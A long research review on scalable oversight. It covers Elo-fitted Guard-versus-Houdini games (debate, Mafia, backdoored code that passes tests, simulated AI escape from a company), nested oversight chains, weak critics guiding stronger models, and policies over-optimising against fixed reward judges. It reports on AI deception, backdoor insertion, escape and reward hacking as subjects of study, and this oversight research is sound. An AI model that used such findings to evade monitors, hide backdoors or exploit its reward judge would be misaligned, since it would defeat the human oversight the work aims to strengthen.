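Two invented games show how much this matters. In both, a model with a general rating of 1,200 has a game rating of 1,000, whether it plays Guard or Houdini, and Houdini's general rating is always 200 points higher than the Guard's. Each cell gives the Guard's game rating, Houdini's game rating, and the Guard's chance of winning.

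| General ratings | Guard slope 1, Houdini slope 0.25 | Guard slope 0.25, Houdini slope 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Guard 1,200, Houdini 1,400 | 1,000 against 1,050: 43% | 1,000 against 1,200: 24% |
| Guard 1,600, Houdini 1,800 | 1,400 against 1,150: 81% | 1,100 against 1,600: 5% |

The general gap is 200 points in all four cells, but the Guard's chance ranges from 5% to 81%. To keep its chance constant, the Guard has to gain $m_H/m_G$ general points for every point Houdini gains, which is a quarter of a point in the first game and four points in the second. The same calculation for critic and policy in the 2022 summarisation grid gives a ratio below one.

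Unless the slopes are equal, the chance of success therefore depends on both the gap between the two models and how capable they are.

### Debates on 20 questions

Engels and colleagues took debate prompts from the 2024 Google DeepMind study. Each debate lasts three rounds, the same debater always speaks first, and the judge cannot read any article the question is based on. The judge plays the Guard, and the debaters together play Houdini, who wins if the judge picks the wrong answer.

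The researchers took 20 questions from each of four collections. The main results come from TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions. There, judges with higher general ratings were right more often, but the debaters' general ratings made almost no difference, so the Guard's curve rose and Houdini's was flat. Story questions gave a similar pattern, as did logic puzzles, though with more noise. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, both curves were mostly flat, so a better judge helped little.

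A flat curve in debate is evidence that having an opponent helps, not that the judge can resist persuasion unaided. When debaters improve, the one defending the correct answer improves along with the one defending the wrong answer, and the two effects can cancel out. In the hidden-story experiments of 2024, judges became less accurate as a consultant who faced no opponent became more persuasive. Engels and colleagues therefore go too far when they call the flat curve promising because it suggests that a good overseer could remain effective against extremely persuasive models.

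Other evidence is slightly more favourable to debate. Kenton and colleagues found that stronger debaters made judges somewhat more accurate, which would appear here as a falling curve for Houdini. Engels and colleagues also found a few slightly negative slopes, but treated them as noise around a flat line and set them to zero in later calculations. If stronger debaters do help the judge, those calculations are a little too pessimistic.

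Twenty questions is also a very small sample. If a judge is right half the time, its measured win rate against one debater model has a standard error of about 11 percentage points. Averaging over many models only partly reduces this error, because they all answered the same 20 questions.

The other games are less like rating answers. In Mafia, five villagers, all Guards, talk and vote to expose the one player who is secretly eliminating them. In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides an error in a working program, which still passes the existing tests, and the Guard has to say whether the program contains a backdoor. In Wargames, an AI spends five simulated months trying to escape from a fictional company while a monitor tries to contain it. A third model narrates the events and decides who won.

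### One large step or several small ones

A developer can use nested oversight instead of setting a weak overseer directly against a very strong model. A trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, and if that succeeds, the stronger model becomes trusted and oversees the next. Smaller steps make each game easier for the Guard to win but require more games, and the Guards must win all of them.

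The trade-off is easiest to see when both slopes are 1. Suppose the total general gap is $\Delta$ and the developer divides it into $n$ equal steps, so that each Houdini is $\Delta/n$ points above its Guard. Let $h$ be the Guard's head start, meaning its lead in the game when both models have the same general ability. At every step, Houdini's game rating then exceeds the Guard's by $\Delta/n - h$. The chance that all $n$ steps succeed is

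$$P(n) = \left(\frac{1}{1 + 10^{(\Delta/n - h)/400}}\right)^{n}.$$

For a total gap of 400 points, this gives the following chances of success.

| Number of steps | No head start | Head start of 400 | Head start of 800 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9.1% | 50.0% | 90.9% |
| 2 | 5.8% | 57.7% | 94.0% |
| 3 | 3.2% | 55.7% | 93.8% |
| 4 | 1.7% | 52.0% | 93.2% |

Without a head start, dividing the gap into several steps always lowers the chance of success. Let $q = 10^{\Delta/(400n)}$ be the odds against the Guard at each of $n$ steps. The chain succeeds with probability $1/(1+q)^n$. Expanding $(1+q)^n$ gives $1 + q^n$ plus other positive terms, and $q^n = 10^{\Delta/400}$ is the odds against the Guard in one large step. The denominator is therefore larger than for a single step, however many steps the developer chooses.

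With a large head start, each step rarely fails, and the chance that the chain fails is roughly the number of steps times the chance that one of them fails:

$$1 - P(n) \approx n \cdot 10^{(\Delta/n - h)/400}.$$

The first factor grows with $n$ and the second shrinks. Setting the derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

$$n^* = \frac{\Delta \ln 10}{400} \approx \frac{\Delta}{174}.$$

The best step size is about 174 Elo points and doesn't depend on the exact size of the head start. For a gap of 400, $n^*$ is 2.3, which agrees with the best value of two in the table's last column.

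Nesting helps most when both the gap and the head start are large. With a gap of 1,200 points and a head start of 800, one step succeeds 9% of the time and seven steps succeed 83%. Engels and colleagues find that nesting does not help in a game that favours Houdini at equal ability, where a single step is best.

Even a favourable game can fall far short of the safety standards in other industries. The researchers cite civil aviation, where the United States requires fewer than one fatality per 100,000 flight hours. The Guard would need a head start of about 2,300 points to reduce the failure rate of a chain across 400 points to one in 100,000.

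### Success rates at a gap of 400

Engels and colleagues then applied this method to the curves they had fitted to the four games, using the best number of steps for each. Their conference paper gives the following success rates for a general gap of 400 points.

| Game | Guard's curve | Houdini's curve | Success at a gap of 400 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Rises | Flat | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Rises faster | Rises | 13.5% |
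| Backdoor Code | Almost flat | Rises steeply | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Rises | Mostly flat | 9.4% |

Another version of the paper gives slightly different figures, 51.4% for debate and 9.8% for Wargames. In both versions, oversight succeeds less often as the overseen model gets stronger.

Wargames has nearly the same pair of slopes as debate but the lowest success rate, because Houdini usually escapes there even from a Guard of similar ability. The Guard's disadvantage shrinks as both models improve, but it is too large to begin with. In Backdoor Code, the Guard starts with an advantage that shrinks as the models improve, so two steps are best over a middle range of gaps and one step is best for larger gaps. In the other three games, the best number of steps rises with the gap.

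A judge who tosses a coin wins half of all debates, so the debate figure of 51.7% may be less impressive than its large lead over the other figures suggests. If it came from a single step, the judge would barely beat chance. On questions where either answer is equally likely to be right, its verdicts would have a Youden's $J$ of about 0.03, which is almost useless as a training signal. If it came from two steps that both had to succeed and were equally likely to, the judge would have to be right about 72% of the time at each, which is respectable.

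The Elo formula does not account for lucky guesses. It predicts that a judge who is 400 points behind in the game will be right 9% of the time, but a judge choosing between two options would be right 50% of the time by guessing, and could stay as low as 9% only if systematically misled. Elo therefore suits games in which a far weaker player almost always loses, rather than debate with two answers.

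### A gap wider than the range of models

The general ratings of the 14 models ranged from 1,103 (a Llama model with three billion parameters) to 1,377 (the version of GPT-4o then used in ChatGPT). The widest gap was 274 points, so no game had a gap of 400. The published rates come from extending the fitted lines beyond the data.

For this extrapolation, Engels and colleagues assumed that neither side reaches a plateau. That is odd for a framework built around plateaus, but they had little basis for estimating a ceiling that none of their models had reached. The extrapolated lines could be badly off. If the estimated difference between the slopes were off by 0.3, the Guard's lead would be off by 120 points after 400 more points on the scale, which is enough to turn an even chance into a 33% chance.

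The horizontal axis is uncertain too. Engels and colleagues suspect that Chatbot Arena's bias towards human taste explains some outliers among the weaker models in the counting game. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 411*, reports on an audit of the site, which found that a few favoured companies could test many versions of a model privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested as many as 27 in the month before it released Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each received a score with a typical random error of 10 points, the highest score would be about 20 points too high.

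Llama 4 was not among the 14 models, and an error of that size would not by itself overturn the results. Each model has the same general rating in both roles, so random errors in those ratings tend to flatten both fitted curves. The finding that one side's curve is steeper than the other's is therefore more trustworthy than the estimate of either slope, and much more trustworthy than an estimated success rate at a 400-point gap.

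### When the steps are not independent

The formula for nested oversight multiplies the success probabilities of the steps, which is correct only if the steps are independent. If two independent steps each succeed 76% of the time, there is a 58% chance that both succeed. That chance could be as high as 76% if the same circumstances caused both failures, and would be 52% if the failures never coincided.

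Errors could also build up in ways that this kind of calculation doesn't capture. The formula treats oversight as a complete success or a complete failure, but a real overseer might leave the next model with a minor flaw that makes it slightly worse at overseeing its successor. Engels and colleagues simulated only single steps, so no model in their games became the trusted overseer of another. They acknowledge this limitation and that dependencies could make errors either compound or shrink.

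A developer would probably also build the chain from its own successive models. In the 2025 comparison of 37 models, verifiers accepted more errors from models in their own family, but the Elo games mostly paired models from different families. Oversight at each step could therefore be harder than the fitted curves imply.

Clark concluded, more hopefully, that people will be able to supervise more capable systems if they limit how fast those systems can act. He suggests that even a dim guard could watch a genius if it could take 100 actions for each one the genius takes. That may be true, but the paper's steps are successive tests that the Guards must all pass, not repeated looks at the same opponent. Backdoor Code comes closest to repeated looks, because the Guard judges each program five times and the majority decides. The 10.0% already includes this voting.

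### Winning a game and rating correctly

A Guard that wins a debate has picked the right answer, as a rater is supposed to do, but a win in the other games can mean something quite different.

Houdini can lose Backdoor Code even if the Guard notices nothing, because it has to write a change that passes the hidden tests and also name an input on which the program goes wrong. It often fails at this in all five of its attempts. Stronger models produced a working backdoor more often, but their backdoors were no more likely to deceive a given Guard. For example, if a weak model writes a working backdoor 40% of the time, a strong one does so 80% of the time, and the Guard misses 30% of the backdoors from either, then Houdini's win rate is 12% with the weak model and 24% with the strong one. That is a gain of almost 150 Elo points, though the Guard catches the same share of backdoors from both.

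Houdini's steep curve in this game therefore reflects programming skill more than skill at deception. The outlook for code review is better than it looks from the 10.0% figure, at least until every model can write a working backdoor. The backdoors were also crude. Most were a single condition that changed the output for one input, and Engels and colleagues say human reviewers would usually find them obvious.

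The rules also don't penalise false alarms. Houdini wins only if the Guard fails to flag the backdoored program, so a Guard that flagged every program would never lose, but a rater who did the same would reject all the good code. *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms* (Sudhir et al., 2025) proposes a measure that avoids this problem, the agent score difference, which captures how much a procedure favours a model that tells the truth over one that deceives. A Guard that flags everything would score zero because it would treat honest and dishonest programmers alike. In an ordinary debate, by contrast, the honest debater wins whenever the judge is right, so both measures would rank judges in the same order.

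In Wargames, the verdict depends on the narrator, which was always Gemini 2.0 Flash. About 12% of its stories feature a scientist named Dr. Anya Sharma, usually as the person the AI tries to manipulate. The researchers tried to make escape harder, for example by telling the narrator to be strict, but this had little effect on the results. They warn that role-playing an escape is very different from escaping, so the high escape rate is weak evidence about real containment.

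Engels and colleagues also only prompted the models to deceive, since many were closed models that they could not train. They note that prompting may understate what a truly adversarial model could do. Training could raise Houdini's curve or make it steeper, and training overseers for the task could do the same to the Guard's curve.

### No refit so far

Nobody appears to have refitted these curves with newer models or a wider range of ratings. Later papers mostly cite the framework as background. *Thinking Out Loud* (2026) uses it to study whether stronger models exploit weaker ones in negotiations, and repeats the original success rates without testing them. *Minimal Oversight* (2026) objects that the results lack a principled theory of how to allocate oversight, and claims to supply one. This objection is a little unfair, since Engels and colleagues derive how many steps to use, though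 only for equally spaced steps and without accounting for the resources each step requires.

The researchers named RLHF and supervised fine-tuning as the settings to try next. There, a Guard win would mean an accurate rating, and the curves would show directly how much weaker than the policy a judge could be and still rate it accurately. Data from actual use may be hard to find, since according to *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026), there is no documented case of a leading AI company using such oversight protocols in production. The closest is probably OpenAI's 2024 plan to use critics in its RLHF labelling.

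## Weak critics whose comments a stronger model uses to revise

Most of the critics described so far wrote for a rater or judge, but a critic can also write for the policy, which then revises its answer. Saunders and colleagues tried this in 2022 with the same model in every role. In several experiments from 2026, the critic was much smaller than the policy, and the policy's answers usually still improved. So even a very weak critic can be useful, at least to a reader that can solve much of the problem itself.

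### A direction that does not mislead

In *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners*, a workshop paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Jin, Li and colleagues (2026) require the critic only to give a "non-misleading revision direction", for example that a condition is missing or that a boundary case needs checking. The strong model works out the rest, so the critic need not solve the task, find every error or plan the revision. They call this weak-critic strong oversight. They contrast it with weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a strong model trains on a weak model's labels, so the weak model has to judge answers that may be beyond its ability.

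Whether a critic's suggestion misleads depends partly on the model using it. An unnecessary reminder to check a boundary case does little harm if the model can check it and find nothing wrong, but a weaker model may change an answer that was already correct.

In the first test, the strong model answered a problem, the weak model criticised the answer, and the strong model revised it. Neither model's weights changed. Jin and colleagues repeated this up to 16 times per problem and counted a problem as solved if any of the final answers was right.

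| Test | Strong model and critic | One attempt: alone, with critic | 16 attempts: alone, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 50.5%, 52.0% | 83.8%, 90.4% |
| IFEval (following precise instructions) | Phi-4 (14B), Phi-4-mini (3.8B) | 61.6%, 72.1% | 77.8%, 90.8% |
| AIME 2024 and 2025 (competition mathematics) | Qwen3-8B, Qwen3-1.7B | 71.7%, 75.0% | 86.7%, 90.0% |

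The AIME critic solved only 40% of the problems in one attempt, so it was clearly weaker than the policy. But the gain on AIME was two problems out of 60, and it disappeared with two or four attempts. The GPQA gain was small with one attempt and is hard to interpret with 16, because the questions have four options. Sixteen random guesses would include the right option 99% of the time, so anything that makes the answers more varied raises the score, and 16 different critiques might make them more varied.

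The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of the critique from the effect of a second attempt, because the strong model always revised its answer when it had a critic but never when it worked alone.

In another part of the experiment, Jin and colleagues picked a single critique per problem and used it for all 16 answers. Where possible, the "best" critique was one that had turned a wrong answer into a right one, and the "worst" was one that had done the reverse. On IFEval, the stronger model still scored 88.0% with the worst critiques, keeping about four fifths of the gain over working alone. Most of that gain probably came from rereading the instructions. On GPQA, it scored 83.3% with the worst critiques, slightly below working alone, and 92.4% with the best. The content of the critique clearly mattered on GPQA, although a critique selected for producing the right answer may simply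 have revealed it.

### Training the policy to do without the critic

Jin and colleagues then trained the strong model to behave as if it had read a good critique. Their method, on-policy critique distillation, repeats four steps:

1. The strong model writes eight answers to each training question.
2. The weak critic comments on each answer, and the strong model revises it.
3. A filter keeps a comment only if the revised answer is correct and the comment passes a check for relevance and usefulness.
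4. A frozen copy of the strong model, the teacher, processes the original answer with the comment in its prompt. The model in training, the student, processes the same answer without the comment and learns to match the teacher's predictions.

For a question $x$, an answer $y$ and a comment $f$, training minimises

$$\sum_{t} \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \;\big\|\; \bar{\pi}_\theta(\cdot \mid x, f, y_{<t})\big).$$

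Here $\pi_\theta$ is the student, $\bar{\pi}_\theta$ is the teacher, and $y_{<t}$ is the part of the answer before token $t$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the student's next-token probabilities are from the teacher's. For example, if the comment points out a missing unit conversion, the teacher should give a lower probability to continuing without one, and the student learns to do the same without seeing the comment. The updated model then writes new answers with different errors, and the critic comments on those.

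On IFEval, Phi-4's average accuracy rose from 61.6% to 68.7% and was still at that level when training ended. This gain is about two thirds of what it got from reading a critique directly, though the critic had received some fine-tuning first. In science, Qwen3-4B trained on 129 questions with a 1.7B critic. Its accuracy on 121 other questions rose from 38.2% to a peak of 42.7%, then fell to 39.3% by the last round. Jin and colleagues emphasise the peak, but they identified it using those same 121 questions, and the final gain of about one point is probably noise.

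A more serious problem is that the filter needs labels showing which revised answers are correct. The researchers propose the method for tasks without reliable labels, but they use such labels throughout their experiments. A developer with these labels could train the strong model on its own correct answers, without the critic. The published results compare the trained model only with itself before training, so they do not show that the critic improves on training with the labels alone.

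### Critic size mattered least

*Asymmetric Capacity Allocation in Self-Refinement Pipelines* gives better evidence on the effect of model size. The researchers had one model write the first answer, a second criticise it and a third revise it. They varied the size of one model at a time, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, and kept the other two at 32 billion. The table shows the difference in percentage points between the best and worst scores for each role. It also shows how much a 0.6B critic added compared with revising without a critique.

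| Task | Size of first writer | Size of critic | Size of reviser | Gain from a 0.6B critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning meetings | 16.0 | 9.0 | 32.0 | 9.7 to 10.3 |
| Summarising news | 10.0 | 8.0 | 23.4 | 4.6 to 5.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 8.7 | 3.9 | 13.4 | 7.9 to 8.0 |
| Speeding up programs | 28.0 | 4.0 | 50.0 | 9.0 to 11.1 |

The critic's size also mattered least in a story-writing task, and in all five tasks when the researchers repeated the experiment with Google's Gemma 3 models. But it still mattered. In meeting planning, the difference between the best and worst critics was almost as large as the gain from using a small critic instead of none.

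The baseline includes a revision without a critique, so the gain of about 10 points in meeting planning can't come from the second attempt alone. But it might come from a reminder that would suit any plan, such as "check every meeting against the person's available hours". The researchers did not test a generic critique, or one written for a different answer. The gains are averages over six sizes of the model that wrote the first answer or revised it, including models as small as the critic, so they do not show how much the critic helped the largest model.

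The 32B critic's main advantage over the 0.6B critic was that it found more errors. In one example, a plan gave Ronald 60 minutes instead of the required 75 and scheduled Nancy before she was available. The 32B critic noticed both errors, but the 0.6B critic noticed only the one in Ronald's meeting. When the researchers scored samples of critiques by hand, 64% of the small critic's critiques on the logic puzzles and 70% of the large critic's contained no misleading advice, and the two critics tended to mislead on the same problems.

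More than a third of the small critic's advice on logic puzzles was at least partly wrong, yet the revised solutions improved by about 8 points. Large revisers seem to have ignored some of the bad advice. The researchers examined 50 cases in which a 0.6B reviser made an answer worse and a 32B reviser did better. In 41 of them, the critique was not misleading, but the 0.6B model had usually damaged correct parts of the answer while trying to apply it. In the other nine, the 0.6B model followed misleading advice that the 32B model ignored. Because of how the cases were chosen, they don't show how often a large model ignores bad advice.

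### The critique and the second attempt

Kim, Khalifa and colleagues (2026) ran the missing controls in *Co-Evolving Actor-Conditioned Critics for Non-Verifiable Generation*, using a writing benchmark scored out of 100. Qwen3-8B revised the same first drafts, which averaged 72.3, under four conditions.

| Feedback given to the reviser | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same generic critique for every draft | +1.01 |
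| A critique written for another draft | +0.55 |
| A critique written for this draft | +2.78 |

About a third of the improvement came from revising again, and the rest required a critique of the draft being revised. The critic was also an 8B model, and Kim and colleagues had trained it to help this particular reviser, so the result doesn't apply directly to weak, untrained critics. An untrained critic with 120 billion parameters produced an improvement of 1.49, only half a point more than revising without a critique.

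Strong revisers depend less on the content of the feedback. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (2026), a large model fixed 86.3% of planted problems without feedback and 95.6% with it, while a small one went from 42.7% to 77.9%. In *Simulating Students or Sycophantic Problem Solving?* (2026), models played students who had made a mistake. The stronger models usually reached the correct answer even when the feedback was about a different mistake, apparently by solving the problem again. When the reviser is strong, an improvement after a weak critique is therefore weaker evidence that the critique helped.

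### Critiques too ambitious for the reviser

A better critique can also include suggestions that the reviser can't carry out. Kim and colleagues replaced an 8B critic with a larger one on 1,000 writing tasks, keeping the draft and reviser the same. A separate model judged the quality of each critique and how fully the reviser adopted it. The table shows the average changes on a 10-point scale.

| Reviser | Larger critic | Quality of critique | Adoption by reviser | Improvement in text |
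|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-32B | +0.17 | −0.17 | +0.06 |
| Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-32B | +0.13 | −0.22 | +0.09 |
| Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-32B | +0.10 | +0.01 | +0.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Llama 70B | +0.32 | +0.04 | +0.13 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Llama 70B | +0.33 | +0.01 | +0.15 |

The most striking example is a martial-arts story in which calligraphy had to shape the characters and the conflict. The 8B critic suggested adding a former rival and giving the mentor a larger role, and the 8B reviser made most of those changes. The 32B critic proposed a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the rival's story, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. The reviser added a few symbols but never connected the rival to the climax. The judge rated the 32B critic's comments higher than the 8B critic's (9.00 compared with 8.33) but rated the reviser's adoption of them much lower (3.50 compared with 8.75).

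Kim and colleagues picked this story because it shows the effect, and they warn against concluding that smaller critics are better in general. For the same reviser, adoption fell by 0.22 on average, less than a twentieth of the fall in the story. Adoption did not fall for the larger Qwen reviser or for either Llama model. In all five rows, the texts improved slightly more with the larger critic. A reviser that carries out half of an ambitious plan gets a low adoption score but may still produce a better text than one that makes every minor correction.

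Changing the reviser had a larger effect. When the same critique of an 8B draft went to the 32B model for revision instead of the 8B model, adoption rose by 1.00 and the improvement in the text by 0.31. Part of that difference would no doubt have appeared without any critique, since the larger model writes better.

### When a critic makes the policy worse

Critiques help on balance only if the policy fixes more answers than it spoils. Let $p$ be the share of first answers that are right, $f$ the share of wrong answers that revision fixes, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy changes by

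$$(1-p)f - ps,$$

which is positive only if $s/f < (1-p)/p$. A policy that starts at 50% can afford to spoil right answers at almost the same rate as it fixes wrong ones. At 90%, the rate of fixing has to be more than nine times the rate of spoiling. A critic that leads to the same $f$ and $s$ can therefore help a mediocre policy and harm a good one.

*Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes* (Polezhaev, Liskavets et al., 2026) found that a critic's advice could hurt a model's performance even when the model failed most of the time. Models had to answer questions by combining facts from several passages, and could ask a critic for advice up to three times. An untrained 4B critic lowered the success rate in four of six tests with larger models. When the passages were supplied, it lowered the success rate of Kimi K3, a large model from Moonshot AI, from 38.6% to 34.4%. The rate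 was even lower, 30.2%, when Kimi K3 was its own critic, so the small critic's size was not the main problem. The advice may have been poor, or may have used up too many of the 8,192 tokens available to the model being advised.

Polezhaev and colleagues then trained the 4B critic with reinforcement learning, using the success of a 4B policy as the reward. The trained critic raised the average success rate in all six tests, and Kimi K3's rose from 38.6% unaided to 51.0%. However, a 4B model trained to answer these questions itself succeeded 49.7% of the time, well above Kimi K3's unaided rate. So although the trained critic was much smaller than Kimi K3, it may no longer have been weaker at this task.

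A strong critic cannot make up for a model's inability to do the task. Mei, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Opera*, used GPT-5.6 Sol as a critic for several coding models. The critic raised Qwen3.5-9B's success rate by 15 points on one benchmark, but on 113 harder engineering tasks, Qwen3.5-9B solved none with or without the critic.

### Why a rater needs a different critique

A policy can use any hint that leads it to a better answer, but a rater has to decide whether the existing answer is right. In the tree problem from the 2026 judge experiments, where the policy's program had the wrong lower bound, "check the lower bound" would help a policy that can derive the correct one. A rater who can't derive it would learn almost nothing from the comment, because a critic could say the same about a correct program.

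Bayes' rule makes this more precise. After reading a comment $c$, the rater's odds that the answer is flawed should be

$$\frac{P(\text{flawed} \mid c)}{P(\text{sound} \mid c)} = \frac{P(c \mid \text{flawed})}{P(c \mid \text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{flawed})}{P(\text{sound})}.$$

If the critic is equally likely to write a comment about a flawed answer and a sound one, the comment doesn't change the odds that the answer is flawed. The stronger model may still improve its answer by following the comment. A specific comment, such as one that names an input on which a program fails, gives the rater something to test. If the test confirms the failure, the rater can reject the answer without knowing how to fix it.

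The two readers also differ in how well they handle bad advice. A strong policy can solve the problem again and discard a comment that conflicts with its solution, but this protection is limited. In *Position Matters More Than Channel* (2026), on borderline questions, a model that could see its own correct reasoning gave up about 2% of its correct answers with or without a note asserting a wrong answer, and about 20% when the note included a false justification. *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct* (2026) reports that models abandoned 62.9% of their correct answers when all their peers gave a wrong one, compared with 15.6% without that pressure.

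A rater who cannot solve the problem has even less basis for judging the answer. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), people saw a model's two most likely answers to low-confidence questions. Their accuracy rose when the model was right but did not improve meaningfully when it was wrong. Showing people evidence they can inspect seems safer. *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025) reports that raters relied too much on a model's verdict when they also saw its reasoning or confidence, but showed no sign of doing so when they saw only evidence or search results. In the fact-checking experiment in *Show me the evidence* (2026), explanations tied to specific parts of the evidence did not increase people's reliance on wrong advice, compared with giving no explanation.

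Revision also lets the policy control how the critique is used. A policy that had learned to deceive raters could fix the harmless flaws and ignore the serious one. "Oversight" therefore overstates what Jin and colleagues tested, since their strong models had no apparent reason to resist correction.

### Giving both readers the same critiques

None of these experiments gave the same critiques to a policy and to raters. To compare how well each uses critiques, researchers could collect a policy's answers, about half of them wrong, to problems with known solutions, and have critics of several sizes review them. Every critique would go both to the policy and to raters who had failed to solve the problem themselves. The policy and the raters would each label the original answer correct or incorrect, and the researchers would compare their accuracy using Youden's $J$. The policy would then revise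 its answer, and the researchers would count how many wrong answers it corrected and how many correct answers it made wrong.

Both readers would need the same controls: a second look without a critique, a generic critique, and a critique of another answer. The researchers should also test a reduced version of each critique that gives its general direction but not the location of the flaw or the evidence for it. If raters do need something to check, the reduced version would help them much less than the full one, but it would help a strong policy almost as much. Misleading critiques should also lower the raters' $J$ more than the policy's.

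Developers could save money by testing critics on a policy's revisions before paying raters, but only if the same critiques help both the policy and the raters. Even between models, the benefit carries over only in part. Kim and colleagues trained critics for three different revisers and used each critic to produce training data for Qwen3-8B. The critic trained for Qwen3-8B led to a gain of 3.63 points, compared with 2.75 for the one trained for Qwen3-4B and 2.29 for the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B. A human rater differs from Qwen3-8B far more than the other two models do.

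## Training a policy against a judge of fixed capability

Most of the experiments so far tested critics and judges on answers that had not been optimized against them. RLHF changes the policy's answers in whatever way raises the judge's score, while the judge usually stays the same, so a judge that is good enough at the start of training may not be good enough at the end.

### What a peak in the gold score shows

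To see when a policy starts to exploit its judge, researchers need a measure of quality that the policy isn't trained against. Collecting human ratings at every stage would cost too much, so they usually choose a large model, the gold evaluator, and treat its verdicts as correct. They train a weaker judge to imitate those verdicts from a limited set of examples, then use that judge to reward the policy. The gold evaluator also scores the policy's answers at intervals during training.

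Both scores usually rise at first. Later, the judge's score keeps rising while the gold score levels off and falls, which researchers call over-optimisation or reward hacking. In one run from *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, the policy's rating from its own judge rose from 1,808 to 1,972 Elo points between steps 320 and 460, while its gold rating fell from 803 to 501. (The two scales are separate, so only the directions are comparable.)

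Exploitation probably starts before the gold score peaks. Up to the peak, real improvements outweigh the damage, and after it they no longer do.

### Two policy sizes in 2022

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used this design with GPT-3 models at OpenAI. Their gold evaluator was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, and their judges were reward models with 3 million to 3 billion. They measured how far training had moved the policy by $d$, the square root of the KL divergence between the trained policy and the original one. Relative to its starting value, the gold score followed

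$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ reflects how quickly the policy improves and $\beta$ how strongly over-optimisation counteracts this. Setting the derivative to zero puts the peak at $d^* = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$, where the gold score is $\beta d^*$. Larger judges had a smaller $\beta$ and about the same $\alpha$, so the policy could train for longer and reach a higher peak. For example, if $\alpha$ is 1, reducing $\beta$ from 0.5 to 0.4 moves the peak from a distance of 2.7 to 4.5 and raises it from 1.36 to 1.79.

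Gao and colleagues found that a larger policy did not exploit a fixed judge sooner, contrary to their expectation. They trained policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters against the same judge. The larger policy started with a higher gold score and gained less from training, but each policy's gold score peaked at almost the same distance from its starting point. The larger policy also moved less far per training step, so if anything it would have taken more steps to peak.

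The researchers tried only two policy sizes. They considered their models too weak to actively manipulate a reward model, and warned that their formula might fail for models that could. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the formula also fits methods that train a policy on preferences without a separate reward model. In that study, smaller policies relied more on simple features such as length, so policy size may affect both when and how a policy exploits its reward.

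### An early peak for the largest policy

*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, from October 2026, tests policies of four sizes and reports different results. All the models are Qwen3 models, and the task is creative writing. The gold evaluator, a 32B model, was trained on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to pick the one with more votes in each pair. It agreed with the votes on 79% of pairs it had not trained on. The judges have 0.6 to 14 billion parameters and were trained on the gold evaluator's choices. Answer-only judges name the better story immediately, while reasoning judges write out their reasoning first.

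The policies had 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. At each step, the policy wrote two stories for each prompt, the judge chose one, and training made the policy more likely to write stories like the chosen one. The main runs lasted about 460 steps, with a gold rating every ten steps.

With a 4B reasoning judge, the 0.6B and 1.7B policies reached their gold peaks near the end of the run, the 4B policy around step 320, and the 8B policy around step 130. The 8B policy still had the highest peak, so a developer who stopped at the right time would have preferred it, but training it to step 320 would have gone well past its best point.

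The researchers suggest that larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, but they caution that their results do not identify a mechanism or show that a larger policy is harmful in itself. The larger policy might simply have changed more per step. The records of how far each policy moved are not enough to check this, because they include smoothed figures and are incompletely documented. The exact steps are also uncertain, because the study reports one run per combination, and in a related run the gold rating rose by 128 points between consecutive evaluations.

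The 8B policy peaked at step 450 when it trained against a 4B answer-only judge, so size alone does not cause an early peak. Answer-only judges also led to higher gold peaks than reasoning judges in seven of the eight matched comparisons, and their average lead across all eight was 126 Elo points. This is surprising, since reasoning judges of every size had agreed with the gold evaluator more often on stories written by people.

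Even among reasoning judges, higher accuracy before policy training did not guarantee a better policy. One 4B judge's accuracy rose from 79.2% to 82.3% over its last 50 steps of training, but the earlier version produced the better policy. Accuracy on a fixed set of stories counts every error equally, but when a policy trains against the judge, an error matters more if it rewards something the policy can easily do more often.

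The same study tested judges larger than the policy. A 4B policy reached a peak gold rating of 1,488 with a 4B answer-only judge and 1,719 with a 14B one. Among reasoning judges, the 14B judge did slightly worse than the 8B one. The next table compares two ways of dividing 12 billion parameters between policy and judge, using the average of each run's five best gold ratings.

| Type of judge | 8B policy, 4B judge | 4B policy, 8B judge |
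|---|---|---|
| Answer-only | 1,645 | 1,513 |
| Reasoning | 1,402 | 1,488 |

A larger policy was a better use of parameters than a larger judge when the judges were answer-only, but the reverse was true for reasoning judges. No single ratio of judge size to policy size was best, even within one model family and one task.

### Policies that also fooled the gold evaluator

A gold score that never falls can also be misleading. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used the reasoning model gpt-oss-120b as the gold evaluator, scoring answers to a wide range of requests on a scale of 0 to 9. They trained Qwen3 judges with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters to predict these scores, then trained three policies, Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B, for up to 1,200 steps.

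The table shows how closely some of the judges agreed with the gold evaluator before policy training (100 is perfect agreement) and how the gold evaluator scored the policies trained against those judges.

| Judge | Agreement before policy training | Policies' final gold scores |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Low |
| 14B, no reasoning, with marking criteria from the gold evaluator | 89.7 | Low |
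| 4B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 85.1 | Low |
| 8B, reasoning, reinforcement learning only | 86.0 | Low |
| 4B, reasoning, first imitated the gold evaluator's reasoning | 85.9 | High |
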